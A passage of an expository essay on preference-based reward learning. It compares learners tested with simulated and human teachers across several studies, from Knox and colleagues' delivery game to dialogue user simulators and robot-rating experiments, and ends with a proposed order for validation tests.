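The regret learner ranks first on the diagonal, but the partial-return learner ranks first in the "worst" column. Someone who knew nothing about how people compare clips, and wanted to avoid the worst result, would therefore choose partial return. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret learner may be more sensitive to a teacher that departs from its model, but they don't find this worrying because people do not appear to judge by partial return. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on human data, which the simulated table cannot provide.

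### Adding a column of people

Knox and colleagues' human data consist of 1,812 comparisons from the 50 people who passed the screening. They used the data in two ways. The first was the comparison of log losses, in which regret (0.57) predicted people's answers better than partial return (0.62) or a coin flip (0.69). The gap could be smaller on randomly chosen pairs, because they deliberately included many pairs on which regret and partial return favour different clips.

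For the second, they hid the rewards and had each learner infer them from the answers. To vary the amount of data, they divided the answers into between 1 and 100 equal parts and trained on each part separately. With about 18 to 91 answers, the regret learner reached a near-optimal policy more often than the other learner. With about 180 or more, both always reached one, although the regret learner's policies usually earned slightly more. At least in this game, whose rewards the participants had been taught, the choice of human model mattered mostly when there were few answers.

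The three-weight model predicted people's answers best, but it did not lead to near-optimal policies more often than the regret learner at any amount of data. A column for people should therefore include the reward earned by the resulting policy as well as the log loss.

The partial-return learner's result also depended on the second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected to help that learner. Some pairs in this batch compared a clip that reached the end of the game with one that did not, and others compared clips that ended at different steps. With only the first batch, which supplied 1,437 of the 1,812 answers, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner scored −12.7, far worse than random moves.

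The second kind accounted for the improvement. When Knox and colleagues removed only the pairs with clips that ended early, the partial-return learner's score fell back to −12.7. A clip that ends early has fewer moves, so the learner can compare it with a longer one to infer whether an extra move is good or bad, which it can't infer from clips of equal length.

The extra batch made the comparison more favorable to the partial-return learner, and reporting both results was the right choice. The two learners were nearly equal with one set of questions, but one of them failed completely with the other. Experimenters who publish such a table should describe how they chose the questions and, if possible, show results for a second set.

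### When the wrong model does little harm

The partial-return learner's recovery is surprising if people judge by something closer to regret. A second paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), examined the off-diagonal cell in which the teacher answers by regret and the learner assumes partial return.

With a regret teacher, the learner ends up treating estimates of the *optimal advantage*, Q\* − V\*, as rewards. Exact estimates would still lead to an optimal policy. Learning can even be faster, because an action's immediate reward already includes its consequences.

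Estimated advantages can all be too high or too low by the same constant. In the game where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The agent therefore earns −2 each time it steps away and back, so it does better to finish. If every estimate is too high by k, it earns −2 + 2k for the same loop. When k exceeds 1, that total is positive, and the agent can collect unlimited reward by never finishing.

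Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters in 90 small grids, varying the number of answers, clip length and noise level, for 1,080 runs in total. They compared the mistaken learner with one that used the same estimates correctly, taking the action with the highest advantage in each state. This second learner is the column's reference. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. When the total was positive, the mistaken learner never finished, which hurt it in tasks where finishing was best and helped it in the others.

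They also found a partial remedy, which was to let some clips run past the end of the task and fix the reward for those extra steps at zero. This gives the learner a reference point for the constant. The highest advantage in each state then moved closer to zero but did not reach it.

They conclude that the wrong assumption is "not ruinous to performance when averaged over many instances of learning", but warn against trusting the partial-return model on this basis, because it often introduces an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing. Their learner could assign a separate number to every action in every state, so the result may not hold for a learner with only a few reward features.

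### Twenty years of cross-testing in dialogue

Researchers who build dialogue systems had the same problem earlier. They train a system by letting it talk to a simulated user, and for years they also tested it on that user. In their tables, each row is a system trained with a different simulated user, so a mismatch means that the system practised with a different user from the one it is tested on, not that it misinterprets feedback. The diagonal, where each system is tested on the user it trained with, has the same weakness as in reward learning.

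*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) trained a flight-booking system with each of three simulated users. The simplest, called Bigram, based its replies only on the system's last action. The Levin user followed more of the structure of a normal conversation, and the Pietquin user also had a goal and a memory. A system earned points for each travel detail it obtained and confirmed, and lost a point for every action.

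The system trained with Bigram scored 129.9 when tested with Bigram. The best of four systems with hand-written strategies had scored 108.2 in recorded conversations with real people, so the trained system seemed better. With the Pietquin user, however, its score fell to 62.9. (The hand-written systems faced real callers and the trained ones simulated users, so the comparison between them is only rough.)

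The Bigram column was also misleading because all three trained systems scored about the same there, although two of them did far better than the third with the more realistic users. An experimenter who tested only with Bigram would have concluded that it made no difference which simulated user a system trained with. Teachers fitted to data carry the same risk, since Schatzmann and colleagues had fitted all three users to the same 697 recorded conversations.

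Diagonal scores can be higher for the system with the worse training. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, point out that systems trained with more complicated simulated users get lower scores because those users are harder to satisfy. Such a system may still do better with real people because it has practised on harder cases. Shi, Qian and colleagues built six simulated users for restaurant booking so that others could compare systems on the same set.

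*ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, reports results with three simulated users, and the ranking of the systems changes with the user they are tested on. The system trained with a rule-based user did well only with that user. The system trained with GenTUS, a user learned from data, came first with the two data-driven users and was only slightly behind with the rule-based one. Unless real people closely resemble the rule-based user, the GenTUS-trained system is the better choice.

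### One assistant, four simulated users

Language models now often play the simulated user, and replacing the model adds a new teacher to the comparison. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark for assistants that watch a person carry out a task and give advice. In the cooking tasks, the simulated user cooks in a virtual kitchen and the assistant can only talk. In one test, the researchers used the same assistant and the same 90 episodes and changed only the model that played the user.

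| Model playing the user | Finished in time | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.2% | 27.8% |

The assistant's success in time ranged from 2.2% to 28.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smallest model had trouble following the complex instructions for playing a user. If so, the 2.2% is due more to the simulated user's poor cooking than to bad advice from the assistant. The top three results differ by at most seven episodes out of 90, which could be chance.

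This test has only one row, so it cannot show whether changing the user would also change the ranking of assistants. Another of their experiments has two rows, a small assistant before and after extra training. The training raised success in time from 33.3% to 42.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the user, and from 64.4% to 67.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Switching to the newer user improved the untrained assistant's result by 31 points, more than three times the gain from training in either column. Comparing the trained assistant in the first column with the untrained one in the second would therefore make the training look harmful.

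### The sentence that each result supports

Tests with simulated teachers can't show that a method is "robust to human error" in general, though authors often summarise them that way. A summary that names the teachers and the comparison better helps readers decide whether the result applies to their own users. In the table below, A and B are learners, and the numbers are placeholders except in the last two rows.

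| Result | What an author can write |
|---|---|
| Low loss, with a matching teacher only | "The learner recovers the reward from simulated people who choose exactly as it assumes." |
| A does better with its matching teacher than B does with its own | "Learning works better if people follow A's model and the learner knows it than if they follow B's model and the learner knows it." |
| Low excess loss with every held-out teacher | "With these four kinds of error, the learner lost at most 3 points more than a learner that knew the teacher's formula." |
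| High loss for the learner, low loss for the reference learner | "The learner fails when people repeat their errors, although their answers contain enough information to succeed." |
| High loss for both | "Fifty answers from this teacher were too few even for a learner that knew its formula, so the test does not show whether a wrong human model does harm." |
| All learners tie in a column | "This teacher does not distinguish between the learners." |
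| A does better than B in every column | "A did better than B with all six teachers we tried." |
| The ranking changes between columns | "The learner that assumes even weighting is the better choice if people give early events more than 75% of their weight, and the other learner is better if they give them between 37.5% and 75%." |
| A does better than B on recorded human answers | "With fewer than 100 answers from trained participants in one delivery game, the regret learner reached a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return learner." |

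## Checking simulated results with real people

A simulated comparison ranks the learners and measures the best one's lead. Both results can change when people give the feedback, so a check with people should measure both again. Many methods never get such a check. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review covering 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of their methods on people other than themselves.

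A full check needs four scores, which come from training two learners on the same task, each once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. If both learners get only human feedback, the experimenter can see which one does better but not whether its lead has changed from the simulation. Training just one learner on both kinds shows how much its score drops with human feedback, but another learner's score might drop less.

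### Two learners and two kinds of ratings

Kharyal and colleagues' study comes closest to this design. Their learner, R4, uses ratings of single clips. It draws one clip from each rating class, ranks these clips by predicted return, and adjusts the reward function until the ranks agree with the ratings. They compared R4 with RbRL, an earlier method that gives each class a fixed range of returns and moves each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its range.

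Their simulated teacher sorts clips into classes by ground-truth return. The proofs about R4 assume that people do the same without error, so this is a matching teacher for R4. They then had eight people rate clips of two simulated robots and trained both learners on 100 ratings per person and task. Seven people rated Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target and should stay there. It is the only task for which the paper lists scores with both kinds of ratings:

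| Final return on Reacher | Simulated ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | −19.9 | −27.7 |
| RbRL | −39.1 | −44.6 |
| R4's lead | 19.2 | 17.0 |

The ranking did not change, and R4 kept most of its lead. R4 also won on the second task, Hopper, where six people rated a one-legged robot, scoring 1,410 to RbRL's 724.

However, the two columns differ in their rating classes as well as in who gave the ratings. The simulated data had four classes with equal numbers of clips, while people used between 4 and 12 classes and sometimes put only one clip in a class. The change in the lead could come from any of these differences. An experimenter can avoid this by having the simulated teacher rate the same clips as the people, on a scale with the same number of classes.

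Kharyal and colleagues also plotted how R4 learned from simulated ratings and from human ratings, and called the gap small. But neither version worked very well. The clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3, which is better than R4 achieved with either kind of rating.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings contain preferences missing from the ground-truth reward, but carelessness or a changing standard could produce the same pattern. The cause matters for R4 because, as they show, it fits the average rating when ratings are noisy, so it still orders clips correctly if better clips get higher ratings on average. Random errors don't change that order, but a shared dislike of fast, jerky movement might. Having each person rate some clips twice would show how much of the variation is random.

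### What an average gap of three points conceals

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares scripted and human teachers for only one learner, its own method VOTP. VOTP starts with ten answered comparisons per dataset, then uses a video model to find similar clips and extends those answers to thousands of unanswered pairs.

The paper reports averages of 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people. Its text mentions six datasets, but the table lists seven, and the averages are correct for seven. The table also gives the same scripted result, 57.6 with a spread of 5.4, for two different arm tasks. The paper's main results also list 57.6 for both tasks, but with spreads of 5.4 and 7.4. Only the repeated spread seems to be a copying error, which doesn't affect the averages.

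Whether three points is a small gap depends on how much the feedback contributed. Another experiment in the paper replaced every reward with zero. The learner trains on recorded behaviour, so it can score well by imitating the recordings, even without any information about the reward.

| Dataset | Scripted teacher | People | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
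| walker2d-medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| door-open | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| drawer-open | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| plate-slide | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| sweep-into | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The scripted answers raised the learner's score about 24 points above what it achieved without any reward, and the human answers raised it about 21. Switching to people therefore reduced the benefit by roughly an eighth, which is still a modest loss.

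The two walker2d datasets account for the whole drop. On the other five, the average was slightly higher with people. On walker2d-medium-expert, the learner did worse with human answers (90.8) than with no reward information at all (100.7). Both scores varied by seven or eight points between runs, so this could be partly chance, but the paper calls the drop "slight", which is hard to square with a fall from 108.1 to 90.8. The score possibly fell this far because VOTP extends each of its ten answers to many other pairs, so one unusual answer can lower the score a lot.

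Human answers can also be better than scripted ones. The comparison leaves out an eighth dataset, hopper-medium-replay, because no method had worked on it with scripted answers, even with a large number of them. The paper used human answers for that dataset instead, and VOTP scored 91.1, compared with 28.0 for a reward of zero. A developer who had tested only with the scripted teacher might have abandoned a method that works with human answers.

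None of this shows whether VOTP would keep its lead over other learners when the teacher changes. The closest evidence is a test on a real robot arm, in which a person answered five comparisons for one task and ten for another. VOTP succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at the first task and 7 of 10 at the second, while a learner without the extended answers succeeded in 5 of 10 at each. VOTP also did better than that learner in simulation, but with so few attempts on the robot, the differences could be due to chance.

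### When the task leaves little to disagree about

A learner can do equally well with people and with a simulated teacher because the task is too easy to judge. In Kharyal and colleagues' Hopper clips, a bad robot falls over and a good one keeps hopping. The clip ends early when the robot falls, so a participant could rate many clips by their length, and almost any reasonable human model would fit those ratings.

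Gridworlds can have the same problem. If everyone can see which path is better, the experiment cannot show what happens when people and the learner's formula disagree. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) explains that researchers like gridworlds because experiments run fast and users need no special knowledge, which are good reasons to start with them.

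Before recruiting anyone, an experimenter can run the matching teacher and the most harmful held-out teacher on the planned pairs of clips and count how often the two favour different clips. If they differ on only 3 pairs out of 100, people will seem to agree with both, so the experimenter should add pairs on which the two teachers differ.

### How participants come to resemble the model

Even when a task leaves room for disagreement, experimenters can remove it by how they prepare participants. Before rating the Hopper clips, participants read a description of good and bad behaviour that was nearly a rating scale: the worst robots fall at once, better ones stand briefly, still better ones hop once, and the best hop repeatedly. Participants could also skip any clip they felt unsure about, and seven of the eight had a background in computing. Their ratings show that R4 can learn from people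 who apply a given standard, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn from people who have to form their own.

Participants need such instructions because they can't judge progress towards a goal they don't know. Ghosal and colleagues' seven participants and the people who played Knox and colleagues' delivery game also worked with assigned rewards. The instructions become a problem when they explain how to weigh one thing against another and the learner's model makes an assumption about how people do that weighing.

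Cao and colleagues collected 400 comparisons from five volunteers for a task in which a robot arm opens a window. Their method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, the baseline it builds on. They didn't run this task with a scripted teacher, so we can't tell whether the lead was larger or smaller with real people.

Cao and colleagues argue that showing the total reward above each clip did not turn the volunteers into scripted teachers. They give an example pair and report that most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total reward in pairs like it, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. This is good evidence that the volunteers did not simply copy the number, but they don't report how often this happened. They also asked the volunteers to avoid ties and offered the number as a tiebreaker, so it probably had the most influence on close calls, where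 people would otherwise have made most of their errors. Hiding the number from half of the volunteers would have shown how much it affected their choices.

Filtering out participants can have the same result without influencing anyone. Suppose experimenters use a clip with an early crash to test attention and drop everyone who prefers it to a clip without a crash. This removes careless people, but it also removes people who watched carefully and had forgotten the crash by the end, the people whose feedback misled the delivery robot. Without them, a learner that assumes perfect memory will look better than it should. Experimenters can instead screen with questions unrelated to the learner's assumptions, such as which key selects the left clip, and report the results with and without the people they dropped.

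### Training people to fit the learner

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to make people resemble the model. They argue that any human model will leave some gap between its predictions and real answers, and that designers can narrow the gap from the human side. They tried three interventions in a delivery game whose rewards all participants had learned:

- **Showing a number.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or its regret.
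- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then answered a question that named it.
- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Each experiment had a control group. The table shows whether the answers moved towards the intended formula.

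| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a number | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one game, answers in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Rewording the question | 9 | A little (p < 0.05) | A little, possibly chance |

They suspect that regret training did not carry over to the second game because the training was tiring. Participants in that group found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return. The control group's answers were also close to the regret formula already, which left less room for improvement.

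In a version of the game with random events, a question reworded to draw attention to where a path leads moved people's answers significantly towards the regret formula, but not towards the formula it was written for. Designers therefore cannot assume that a question works as intended without testing it.

Answers closer to the learner's formula usually produced better reward functions, with one exception. People trained on partial return followed that formula more closely than the control group did, but their answers led the learner to near-optimal behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward under the partial-return model, even from answers that follow it closely.

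It is reasonable to treat such training as ordinary design, because every interface has to ask some question and no wording is neutral. If a company sells a robot with a ten-minute lesson on how to compare clips, people who have taken that lesson are the right participants for a test. Training may also be easier than finding a formula that fits everyone, and it lets designers choose a formula that is simple to compute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express what they want without changing what they want.

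Their experiments can't fully confirm that last point, because the participants were pursuing assigned rewards. People also seem able to follow a rule without accepting it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. If an owner answers by a rule they only half agree with, the robot may learn the rule's priorities instead of the owner's.

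The groups also lost very different numbers of people to filtering. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group, for poor comprehension or for preferring a clip that ended in disaster. They replaced them until each group had ten people. The regret lessons may have helped people understand the game. If so, the control group consists of people who understood it without that help. In the rewording experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people.

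Training participants is fair if the eventual users will get the same training and the test includes an untrained group to show how much the result depends on it. If only the participants are trained, the test is partly circular again, because the experimenters have taught people to behave like the simulated teacher that matches the learner's model. Training that shows people the true return fails the first condition in almost every real use, because a robot that could display the return would not need to learn it.

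### The order of the tests

Human participants are expensive, and each person sees a task for the first time only once, so it makes sense to settle everything else beforehand and use their time for a question that simulation cannot answer. The two learners for the delivery robot show how each step can prepare for the next. One assumes that people weigh all events evenly, and the other that they give early events half weight.

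1. **Matching test.** Each learner gets answers from its own matching teacher. If it fails to recover the collision penalty, the experimenter looks for bugs, uninformative clips or too few answers. Until this works, a failure with people would be impossible to interpret.
2. **Held-out teachers.** The experimenter changes one assumption at a time and increases each flaw in steps. Suppose random errors and false beliefs leave the ranking unchanged, but the learners swap places when the teacher gives early events less than 75% of their weight. Memory is then the assumption to study.
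3. **Data-derived teacher.** The experimenter fits the weight of early events to recorded answers. An estimate of 0.95 with a narrow margin would favour the first learner and make a large study of memory unnecessary. An estimate of 0.6 with a range from 0.4 to 0.8 would leave the choice open.
4. **Human check.** New participants answer questions that can settle what the recordings left open.

For the last step, the experimenter could use pairs of clips that differ only by one early collision and other pairs that differ only by one late collision. If late events keep their full weight, the weight of early events is

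w = ln(odds of avoiding the early collision) / ln(odds of avoiding the late collision)

If people avoid the early collision 73% of the time and the late one 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 and 2, so their ratio, w, is 0.5. Both β and the size of the penalty cancel out of this ratio. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to teach participants how bad a collision is, which removes one way the test could become circular again.

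An 80% chance of distinguishing a weight of 0.5 from the critical value of 0.75 requires roughly 350 answers of each kind, or 14 people giving 50 answers each. The real number would be higher, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and people differ in how much they mind collisions. A study with five volunteers and randomly chosen clips would therefore probably be inconclusive.

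The experimenter should also train both learners on ordinary clips that the new participants have compared, and have the simulated teachers answer the same questions. This provides the four scores for checking the ranking and the lead. It can also reveal flaws that nobody thought of, which steps 2 and 3 cannot examine. If both learners do much worse with people than with every simulated teacher, people are probably departing from the model in some other way. The experimenter can look for that departure in the answers that none of the teachers predicted, and build a new teacher that makes the same errors. If a learner is revised using that teacher, checking it would require new participants.
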